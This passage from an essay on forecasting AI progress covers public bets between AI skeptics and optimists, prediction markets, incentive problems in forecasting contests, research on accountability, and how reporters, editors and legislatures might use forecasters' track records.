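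Litt's odds implied that he was at least 75% sure of winning. In February 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose, and that he had misjudged even the models that already existed (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded the bet in August, with more than three years left and no AI paper yet accepted by the journal. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explained that he had wrongly assumed models would need most of the skills a human mathematician uses, when their superhuman knowledge made up for many of the skills they lacked. Three months later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory.

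Losing one bet at 75% confidence doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since a well-calibrated person loses a quarter of such bets. Besiroglu won $750, but Litt's explanation is more valuable because it alerts other forecasters to an assumption that many skeptics shared.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

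At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Marcus needs only 9%. Marcus and Brundage warn readers in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and they are right, because anyone offered ten to one should take it whether they are 10% or 99% sure of winning. In January 2025, a small crowd of forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, so Brundage was offering much better terms than he needed to.

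The stakes are also smaller than they look. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

The judges will rule after the deadline. The right-hand column below is a rough estimate of where each task stood in early December 2026.

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it | Open |
| Answer similar questions about a new novel | Probably met |
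| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Within reach, since software can check citations |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Open, and partly a matter of taste |
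| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Open, and partly a matter of taste |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Strong case in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Probably met |

At the end of 2025, Taylor thought that AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not as many as four of the ten tasks. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, agreed that no system had done more than four, "or maybe any". Much of the change since then has been in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic models used by the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced the Riemann proof, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The proof is strong evidence on the last two tasks in the table. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics,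 the judges may ask how much Alpöge contributed, and the agreed test for converting proofs requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas.

The video-game task is harder to judge. Ajeya Cotra, who graded ten forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), had given AI about an 80% chance of passing the Pokémon test that year, but the bet requires AI to learn almost any new game within hours.

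Even if Brundage gets the four tasks that look met or close, he needs four more. He could win without the book or the screenplay, but only by getting everything else. The word "reliably" in the coding task could therefore decide the bet, and so could a rule that lets the judges count a task nobody has done if it would have been feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

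### Offers nobody took

Elon Musk has ignored a series of challenges from Marcus. In 2022 Musk said that AI might match human intelligence before 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against it, as Astral Codex Ten noted. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) made the offer in *Fortune* that June, under the title *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. After Musk's 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any one human, Marcus offered to bet $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million.

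Musk's silence is weak evidence that he didn't believe his forecasts, because busy people ignore most challenges. Suppose he would accept such an offer 10% of the time if he believed the forecast and 1% of the time if he didn't. For a reader who had thought belief and disbelief equally likely, his silence lowers the probability that he believed the forecast from 50% to 48%. Acceptance would have raised it to 91%.

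Musk's wealth makes the silence even harder to interpret. To someone with $500 billion, losing $10 million is like losing $2 to someone with $100,000. The sum was too small to influence Musk, so his reputation was the main thing at stake. A graduate student, by contrast, may have to refuse a $10,000 bet even at excellent odds because they could not afford to lose.

People can also refuse a bet because its terms test the wrong thing. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a bet that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer as saying he chose the economy because unemployment and GDP are measurable and AGI isn't. To win, deBoer needs all of a long list of conditions to hold, including unemployment of at most 18% and GDP at most 35% above its 2026 level.

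Critics complained that deBoer could hardly lose with thresholds that wide. He replied that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. He also needs every condition to hold. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* gives eight of them probabilities of 87% to 92% each. If they were independent, the chance of all eight holding would be only 42%. They aren't, since one crisis would break several at once, so his real chance on those eight is probably between 42% and 87%. The bet can't settle an argument about what AI will be able to do, because someone who expects spectacular AI and a slow economic response should also take deBoer's side.

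### Long waits and single results

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the optimist can pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan (2017) published the terms, and he later announced a similar bet with Greg Colburn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, for $250 up front and $500 in 2030.

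Yudkowsky is in effect borrowing for 13 years at about 5.5% a year above inflation. He breaks even at a 35% chance of doom if he could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, and at a zero chance if he would otherwise have borrowed at that 5.5% rate. The bet is therefore weak evidence of how worried he is. It also doesn't show that Caplan is confident, since if he could also earn 2% elsewhere, he comes out ahead as long as he thinks the chance of doom is below 35%.

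A single bet gives only one result, however long it runs. When the economist Tyler Cowen lost a bet about unemployment to Caplan, a commenter on Caplan's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016) pointed out that Cowen had needed only about a 9% chance of winning to justify his side. He should have expected to lose. Cowen complained that bets end up being about the bettors' relative status, which is often true, though it sounds like resentment at losing.

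Long winning streaks can mislead too. A reader told Caplan (2016) that someone who wins every bet has probably passed up many good ones. A bettor chooses the question and the opponent, so a perfect record may show skill at finding people who will accept bad terms.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets many people bet on the same question. Each share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 63 cents is a rough forecast of a 63% chance. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. A market can also give a running estimate of how a private bet will turn out. Manifold's market on the Litt bet stood at 56% in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026, when almost 300 people had traded on it.

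Markets price distant, unlikely events badly. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening within three years, but shares that pay a dollar if it happens cost 5 cents. A trader who bets against it pays 95 cents for a near-certain dollar, but earns only about 1.7% a year, which a savings account may beat. The price can therefore stay at five times the true chance because traders have too little incentive to correct it.

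The other weakness is that bets can be hard to settle correctly. In June 2022, Alexander bet that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes. He claimed victory that September, but an independent evaluation rejected the claim, so a market that had paid out on it would have paid the wrong people. Two more generators fell short in January 2024. He finally won with ChatGPT in 2025, according to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025).

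Friends can settle bets on trust. Caplan is the judge in his own bet with Holden Karnofsky about AI and economic growth, and says in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he will try to deserve that trust. Strangers trading for money usually want a mechanical rule, which may not match the question they meant to settle. Struct's *Will OpenAI GPT score at least 35 on Humanity's Last Exam* shows a market with 203 traders and $66,000 in volume that depended entirely on what one official leaderboard listed by June 30, 2026. If the leaderboard's owners had been slow to test a model, "no" would have won however good the model was. Forecasters allow for such problems. Another of Marcus's bets, about robotaxis, is the subject of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025), where eight people put an 8% chance on neither man winning.

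### When only the best score wins

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But a contest with one prize can favor exaggeration, because forecasters have to beat everyone else's score to win. Suppose a rival says that an event has a 60% chance, and you agree. If you also say 60%, you tie and win the prize on a coin toss half the time. If you say 61%, you win whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, and your expected Brier score is only 0.0001 worse.

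Your rival can reason the same way and say 62%. This stops only when you both say 100%, even though you both believe 60%, because whoever then gave a lower number would win only if the event didn't happen, which you both think is 40% likely. If you had both believed 40%, you would both have ended up saying 0%.

Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analyzed a more general case in 2007, in which two forecasters care partly about their own score and partly about beating each other. The more they care about winning, the more they are tempted to distort their forecasts, typically by reporting probabilities more extreme than the ones they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and expects the other to say 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't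 happen, a 20% chance by her own estimate, whereas reporting 91% gives her an 80% chance of winning.

Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data-science site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

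### Lotteries and better crowds

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed, non-random rule for picking the winner can always make an honest report better than every false one. The rule has only one possible result per contestant, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth.

Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize and gains half the amount by which their Brier score beats the other's. If one says 60%, the other says 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, so their chances are 44% and 56%. Each forecaster's chance now improves in proportion to any improvement in their own Brier score, so the honest report is best again. Saying 61% when you believe 60% lowers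 your chance of winning by one in 20,000.

The drawback is that luck plays a large part. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 50% for each of 100 coin flips and another says 70%. If both report what they believe, an ordinary contest picks the better forecaster about 98% of the time, but the series of lotteries does so only about 65% of the time. With enough events, the lotteries almost surely pick the best forecaster, but the number needed can be very large.

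In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used such a lottery. Organizers don't want to tell the best forecaster that someone else won the draw. The paper's method, also called WOMAC (short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), finds the combination of the other forecasters that has best predicted outcomes. It then scores each person, without a lottery, by how close their forecast is to that combination's forecast rather than to the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% scores badly in an ordinary contest. Under WOMAC, that forecast might be compared with a crowd estimate of 4%, and the forecaster would score well.

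On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted people's performance on new questions better than ordinary scoring did. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that its incentives are hard to analyze directly, but they prove that scoring against the true probability, if anyone knew it, could give forecasters an incentive to be honest in a wide range of cases. WOMAC could also penalize people for being right about AI. Anyone who in 2022 had given AI a 60% chance of the gold medal it later won at the mathematical olympiad would have been far from the best crowd's forecast, and would have received a worse WOMAC score on that question as a result.

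Ordinary contests don't always encourage so much exaggeration. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that two rivals will report roughly what they believe if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the events and what the other will say. The race from 60% to 100% depended on each side knowing the other's number. But they also disprove the common belief that honesty is always the best strategy when there are enough questions. A forecaster who is far ahead should protect that lead by moving their forecasts closer to their rivals'. In one of their examples, with at least 32 events and rivals who know nothing and say 50%, a forecaster who is rightly 90% sure has a better chance of winning by saying 70%.

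### Fame as a prize

Fame also goes to a few winners, and the people who award it decide what counts after seeing the outcome. If Monroe and colleagues' finding applies here too, newcomers make public forecasts that are too bold, and established experts, who can protect a lead by staying close to what everyone else says, make forecasts that are too timid.

Some spectacular successes are also bound to happen by chance. If 200 commentators each make a different prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about four will be right, and those four may know no more than the other 196. Readers will remember the four, each of whom can truthfully say that hardly anyone else predicted the same thing.

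Contest organizers can avoid this by paying everyone according to their score instead of giving one large prize. Few do, according to Witkowski and colleagues, because many small payments are a nuisance to make and a large prize brings publicity. Netflix would have got far less publicity for its contest to predict film ratings without the $1 million prize. Newspapers and broadcasters have the same difficulty, because a forecaster who predicted the last big surprise is easier to advertise than one who has been slightly better than average for ten years.

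## Does keeping score change what people say?

Scoring forecasters can help readers decide whom to trust even if it doesn't change what the forecasters say. Many people who keep score also hope that anyone who expects to be graded will think harder and make fewer careless claims. Psychologists have studied how accountability affects people's judgment since the 1980s, mostly in laboratories, and have found that it can improve judgment, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

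### Before and after people commit themselves

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability helps mainly when people learn about it before they commit themselves to a view and don't know what their audience thinks. Under those conditions, people tend to criticize their own reasoning in advance, because they can't guess which objections will come up. They can just agree with the audience if they know its opinion, and they tend to focus on justifying what they said if they have already committed themselves.

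Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) reports that in some studies, people who were held accountable gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their views. In others, they stuck more stubbornly to failing investments or let nearly irrelevant information distract them.

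Most AI commentators are in the unfavorable position on both counts, because they have been on record for years and know what their audience wants to hear. A skeptic's subscribers often pay to read that AI is overhyped, while a chief executive's investors want to hear that it will transform the economy. Holding these commentators to account may therefore lead them to stress what their audience will accept instead of the most accurate information. This sometimes happened in the experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement.

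If the same holds for commentators, grading their old columns will mostly produce excuses, even if the grades are useful to readers. Telling them beforehand that someone will grade their claims is more likely to change what they write. But they may just make fewer predictions with dates, as Ed Zitron did, which would protect their records without improving their judgment.

### Ten months of graded forecasts

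Most of the laboratory studies lasted one session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters knew. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test, which was part of a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, the 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could revise their forecasts at any time. They were mostly well-educated volunteers, and 39% had taken part the year before.

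Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute course on forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters under outcome accountability were judged only on accuracy and received a Brier score whenever one of their questions settled, about three times a month. Those under process accountability were judged only on the quality of their reasoning and received a monthly score out of 100. Half of that score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. A hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and reasoning.

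The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast, on the doubled scale where 2 is worst. The last column gives the probability that someone would have to assign to the actual outcome of every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| Accountable for | Brier score (doubled) | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |
| Both | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |

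The process group did worse than both other groups by more than chance would explain. The gap was much less clear among individual forecasters. Those in the process group had slightly worse Brier scores than those in the outcome group, but their absolute errors did not reliably differ. A single columnist's forecasts would therefore probably improve less than the table suggests.

Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, as one would expect if people were learning from their results. These forecasters had more than 130 questions with clear answers and frequent feedback, though, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold with less practice. A commentator who makes a dozen gradable claims a year, some of which won't be settled until 2030, has far fewer chances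 to learn.

### The comparison with no accountability

The study's most striking numbers are also its least reliable. In a separate comparison, the average forecast scored 0.41 for people with no accountability and 0.28 for people with outcome accountability, where lower is better. Those scores are equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 55% every time and 63% every time, respectively. Chang and colleagues conclude that judging people on outcomes improved accuracy about twice as much as judging them on process, compared with no accountability.

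The people with no accountability weren't a proper control group, though. They had come to the competition through media coverage of earlier years, faced fewer entry requirements and used a separate website. According to the paper's methods section, the researchers randomly assigned these recruits to outcome accountability or none, but according to its results section, assignment to the control group wasn't random and the people in the comparison "were not well matched". Differences between the participants may therefore explain part of the gap.

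The control group also received no training. Chang and colleagues argue that this hardly mattered, because outcome-accountable forecasters without training did as well as those with it. But *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), from the same research program, found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Even an 11% improvement would account for only about a third of the gap between 0.41 and 0.28.

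A harder problem is that the control group received no feedback on their reasoning or results. The other participants may have done better because they felt pressure to be right, or because they could see where they had gone wrong. If the improvement came from feedback, a private report to each commentator might work as well as a public ranking and provoke less defensiveness, but if it came from pressure, the report has to be public.

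People who forecast in tournaments seem to judge their own knowledge fairly well. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over three years. The anonymous experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study were overconfident, but they were different people answering different questions, so the comparison can't show that accountability caused the difference. Good calibration on world politics also doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI, since even superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chances at the mathematical olympiad.

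### What process accountability is good for

The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Chang and colleagues gave the written explanations to other trained forecasters, who could then revise their own forecasts. Readers did so 10.6% of the time when the explanation came from the process group, 9.9% when it came from the hybrid group and 8.2% when it came from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of revisions improved the reader's accuracy, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group wrote the explanation. For every 1,000 readings, the process group's explanations therefore led to about 90 better forecasts and the outcome group's to about 70.

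A columnist's explanation reaches many more people than that, so the benefit to readers could easily outweigh a small loss in the columnist's own accuracy. But newspaper readers haven't taken a forecasting course, and a persuasive column may move them in the wrong direction more often. The hybrid looks like the best model for public commentary because it came close to the best group on both accuracy and persuasion. To follow it, a registry could publish the speaker's reasoning beside the grade and have someone assess both.

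Tetlock and Mellers explain how each kind of accountability can go wrong. People who answer only for their reasoning may learn to look rigorous instead of learning about the world. In 2007, the official standards for US intelligence analysts contained eight requirements. Accuracy came last, with a note that it is sometimes hard to establish. People who answer only for results may manipulate them. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make earnings rise each year. Similarly, a forecaster may persuade a grader to count "right but too early" as a hit.

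Pressure for results can also change which mistakes people make without making them any better informed. Tetlock and Mellers use the example of analysts who must judge whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence will be ambiguous however hard they work. If their superiors punish them only for missing a weapons program, they will raise more false alarms. Similarly, a registry that listed only missed deadlines would encourage people to predict later dates, and one that listed only failed claims that AI would never do something would encourage them to say that anything is possible.

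### Whether forecasting makes people more moderate

The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether forecasting changes people's opinions as well as their probability estimates. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, describes how they recruited people for a months-long tournament and randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group. One question was whether President Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the United States was leaving a Pacific trade agreement. According to a summary by the forecasting company Good Judgment, the forecasters ended up with more moderate views on a variety of policies than the control group, and saw the other side as less extreme.

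This comparison is fairer than the one between 0.41 and 0.28 because everyone had volunteered and the forecasters were chosen at random. But the control group did no forecasting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of thinking carefully about politics for months. Harford also doesn't say how large the change was.

In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, three psychologists group tournaments with other exercises that make people humbler about what they know, such as explaining how something works. Early experiments suggested that explaining a policy made people's views on it more moderate. When other researchers repeated the exercise, participants reported understanding the policies less well, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Humility may therefore not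 lead to moderation as easily as the theory assumes.

The John Templeton Foundation funded a later tournament, which ran from 2022 to 2024, to test whether forecasting could, in the foundation's words, "depolarize heated debates". Its published results are mostly about other questions. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, analyzed 518 members of the public who forecast climate, poverty and armed conflict. Some saw similar forecasts from supposed teammates and others saw diverse ones. Those who saw similar forecasts felt warmer toward conservatives, which advocates of diverse viewpoints would not expect. But everyone in the study made forecasts, so it doesn't repeat the earlier comparison with people who made none.

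*Predicting progress* followed 520 people over the three years and found that those who were humbler about their knowledge forecast more accurately. This doesn't show that forecasting made them humble. In a smaller comparison, *Does participation in forecasting tournaments promote intellectual humility?* (Lau, 2022) found that 24 superforecasters revised their forecasts more often than 19 subject experts, but with so few people the difference could have been due to chance.

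The same tournament tested more directly how grades affect people. In the second and third years, the organizers told participants how they had done, with messages such as "You scored among the bottom 5% in the tournament". According to Futurescape's *The tournament*, this let them test how praise and criticism affected later accuracy and openness to teammates' ideas. The page doesn't report the results.

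Even if forecasting reliably made people more moderate, that would help some debates about AI and harm others, because moderate forecasts are better only when the truth lies in the middle. On mathematics, the few people whose forecasts had sounded extreme were much more accurate than most AI researchers.

### Letters to state legislators

All these forecasters had agreed to be scored. Politicians are a better test of how scoring affects people who haven't agreed to it. In the months before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, ran an experiment with 1,169 state legislators from nine US states where the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had a local partner.

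The researchers randomly divided the legislators into three groups. They sent one group three letters between August and October about how a bad rating could damage a politician's reputation and chances of reelection. Each mailing included two examples of PolitiFact's harshest rating, "pants on fire", one for each party. A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to test whether legislators changed their behavior merely because someone was watching. The third group received nothing.

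During the campaign, PolitiFact or news articles questioned the accuracy of 1.0% of the legislators who had received the warnings (four people) and 2.7% of those in the other two groups combined (21 people), according to Reason's *Does Correcting Politicians Make Them More Truthful?*. The warnings therefore seem to have cut the rate by almost two-thirds.

That estimate depends on very few people. If the warnings had done nothing, about eight of the 25 legislators would have been in the warned group, but only four were. By Nyhan and Reifler's test, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. A simpler calculation that gives each of the 25 a one-in-three chance of being in the warned group puts the probability of four or fewer at about 5%. The study also counted how often others questioned a claim, not how many claims were false, so some legislators may have avoided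 criticism by saying less or being vaguer.

The warning letters seem to have annoyed people. Both the warning and neutral letters came with a prepaid postcard to sign and return, and 21% of the warned legislators did so, compared with 34% of those who received the neutral letter.

Legislators resemble AI commentators more than tournament volunteers do, because they were speaking in public with their careers at stake. But Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators because they expected them to be sensitive to fact-checking. State legislators get little press coverage, so one bad story matters more, and they have less money to answer it with advertising. Many also open their own mail. More powerful people have less to fear, and in 2012 a presidential candidate's pollster said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers." A newsletter writer with a few thousand readers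 might react the way state legislators did, but Elon Musk probably wouldn't.

The threat was also immediate. A fact-checker can expose a false statement about a budget before the election, but nobody can show this year that a forecast for 2030 is wrong.

### Analysts who please their employers

Financial analysts publish forecasts for a living, and company earnings show within months who was right. If keeping a good record of forecasters' accuracy were enough to discipline them, it should work for analysts. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) tested this in *Analyzing the Analysts* by comparing analysts' earnings forecasts with their later job moves.

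Analysts who forecast relatively well were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, both when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

These are correlations, so something else about the optimists might explain part of their success. Still, brokerage firms had an obvious reason to reward them, since optimistic forecasts help to sell shares. The head of an AI company who is raising money is in much the same position as an analyst covering a stock that the analyst's own firm is selling. Executives also answer to people who may profit from an exaggerated forecast before anyone can check it. Independent skeptics, by contrast, may depend for their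 income on readers who want to hear that the boom will end. A public record wouldn't remove the financial reward for either group, so it would have to compete with it.

### How to test it on claims about AI

No study seems to have tested whether keeping score changes what people say about AI in public. The closest thing is a conjecture in *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) that people on opposite sides of a polarized debate would "learn to make more circumspect claims" if they competed in forecasting tournaments. Few prominent AI commentators have entered one, and those willing to are probably the ones who need it least.

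Researchers could adapt the experiment on legislators instead. They could list 160 people who regularly make public forecasts about AI, choose half at random, and send them a letter saying that a registry will grade everything they predict over the next year. Graders who don't know who received a letter would then assess both groups. Accuracy would take years to measure, but a change in wording would show up within months. If 40% of the people who received no letter made a categorical claim in their next forecast, compared with 20% of those who received one, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 2.7% to 1.0%, as among the legislators, would take nearly 1,000 people in each group.

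The researchers would also have to count how many gradable forecasts each group made, because the number of categorical claims would fall whether columnists became more precise or more vague. After receiving a letter, a columnist might replace "never" with "a 5% chance by 2030", which would be a success, or with "AI still has a long way to go", which readers couldn't check.

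## Using track records in journalism and policy

A reporter can ask a speaker for a probability and a date in the next interview, whereas a trial of warning letters would take months to organize. Editors, legislative committees and government agencies can start using track records almost as easily. Deciding how much a record should count is harder, especially when the claim concerns the distant future or AI itself.

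### Questions for an interview

When someone says that AI can't do a job, the reporter should find out whether the claim describes today's systems or predicts what later ones will do. If it describes today's systems, the reporter can ask which one the speaker tried, when, and on what task. If it is a forecast, the reporter can ask for a date, a probability, and an example of what would prove it wrong. If the speaker won't give a number, the reporter can briefly say so in the article. In either case, the reporter should also ask whether the speaker or the speaker's employer gains if people believe the claim.

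Many prominent people will refuse to give explicit numbers. Philip Tetlock explained why at a conference in June 2026, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). High-status experts have little to gain from giving numbers, because "the best they can do is tie", and they lose status if they are wrong. A vague phrase like "a distinct possibility" carries no such risk. A refusal would look odder if reporters asked everyone for a number.

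Gary Marcus complains that technology reporters pass on executives' forecasts without looking up earlier ones. But ignoring executives would also have misled readers. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, says he had to judge whether Hassabis "is a serious person or not", and that this was the biggest influence on his forecast.

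Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI's agents found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Hassabis had the wrong company, but the date he predicted was only about two months too early. A reporter who dismissed his remark as hype would have left out one of the better forecasts of the period.

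Reporters also need to check what question a forecast answers before they print the number. Mayland gave AI a 2% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2027 figure was so low because the question required the institute that awards the prizes to accept the solution, which it does only after a two-year wait. He will probably get an excellent score for that 2%, even though AI found a proof in 2026. A headline such as "Superforecaster gives AI a 2% chance" would have misrepresented his view of the technology.

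### What an editor can print

An editor can make these questions a house rule and add the speaker's earlier forecasts on the same subject. To avoid picking only the embarrassing ones, the rule could be to print the last three whose deadlines have passed. For Dario Amodei, one entry might read:

In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Six months later, an outside estimate was that AI wrote about half of the code merged at Anthropic. By May 2026, the company put that share above 80%.

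This takes three sentences, and readers learn that Amodei was early as well as wrong. The bare "missed" on AI Forecast Ledger leaves out that he was early. The editor should also put each new deadline in the newsroom calendar, or nobody will remember to check it.

Newspapers could hold their own columnists to the same rule. In a 2015 article on the site Good Authority, Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen proposed that opinion writers make one testable prediction a week, which would give readers about 50 results after a year. Those results would be roughly enough to expose severe overconfidence, but far too few to rank two good columnists. They expected resistance, because overconfident polemics attract clicks, but hoped a few brave writers would go first.

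Vox's Future Perfect section has published its writers' forecasts for the coming year with probabilities, then graded them. This tests the writers but not the people they quote. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, comes closer to a full comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons. The page keeps questions that have been settled or that Metaculus has cancelled.

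Bright Line Watch also prints the date of each forecast. One AI system answered on June 16 and the experts as late as July 27, so the experts had up to six more weeks of news. Without the dates, readers might mistake that advantage for skill. It is still unknown whether such comparisons help readers choose better whom to believe.

### Testimony and decisions

A legislative committee, unlike a newspaper, can ask every witness the same questions in writing before a hearing. Staff from the two parties could agree on three questions. For a hearing on AI in medicine, one might be "What is the chance that by December 31, 2028, US regulators will have approved an AI system to read chest X-rays without a radiologist's review?" Each witness would give a probability and a short reason, and the committee would publish the answers with the testimony. When the deadline passes, the staff would invite each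 witness to comment, then publish the outcome with any replies. Members would have the results the next time one of those witnesses appeared.

If five witnesses at a hearing each answered the same three forecasting questions, there would be 15 forecasts but only three outcomes, too few to show who was the best forecaster. The transcript would at least show what each witness expected, which is rarely clear when testimony is full of "could" and "may".

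The committee should also ask witnesses about their interests. The US House of Representatives already requires outside witnesses to disclose related government grants and contracts, and positions in organizations with a stake in the subject. For AI hearings, a committee could also require them to disclose shares, stock options and consulting fees, and could ask critics whether they earn money from books, newsletters or investments that depend on the boom ending.

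An agency should start with the decision it has to make. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told the June conference that researchers often start from the academic literature, when they should start by asking which questions policymakers care about. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether a policy would change it. A more useful question for an agency is how likely an AI-run cyberattack would be with and without a proposed security rule.

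Sarma and colleagues also advise agencies to decide in advance which events will make them revisit their plans. Their examples are AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. An agency could write down how it will respond to each event, so that officials don't have to agree on whose forecast was right before acting. Sarma and colleagues also want the institutions that forecast AI companies' futures to be independent of those companies. They disclose that language models from three of the companies did most of the drafting of their report, while humans directed and checked the work.

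The best-known public trial is the US intelligence agencies' four-year forecasting tournament. According to Good Authority, its superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The comparison was between groups, so part of that gap may come from how the organizers combined the forecasts. The tournament measured only the forecasts, and better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions. Britain's government launched an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020.

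### How far a good record reaches

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament on existential risk to test whether people who forecast well over a few years have distinctive views about the rest of the century. It compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A committee that invited only the most accurate quarter of participants would therefore have heard much the same estimates of long-run risk as one that ignored accuracy.

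Luck could hide a real relationship, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a particular view is 0.4, but luck accounts for 70% of the variation in people's scores. The correlation with those scores would then be only 0.4 × √0.3, or about 0.22. Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, not that they are right.

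Forecasting skill may not carry over between subjects. The superforecasters had earned the name mostly in geopolitics, and they predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than the experts did. So a good record in one subject is a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts in another, whether they are moving from elections to AI or from AI benchmarks to unemployment.

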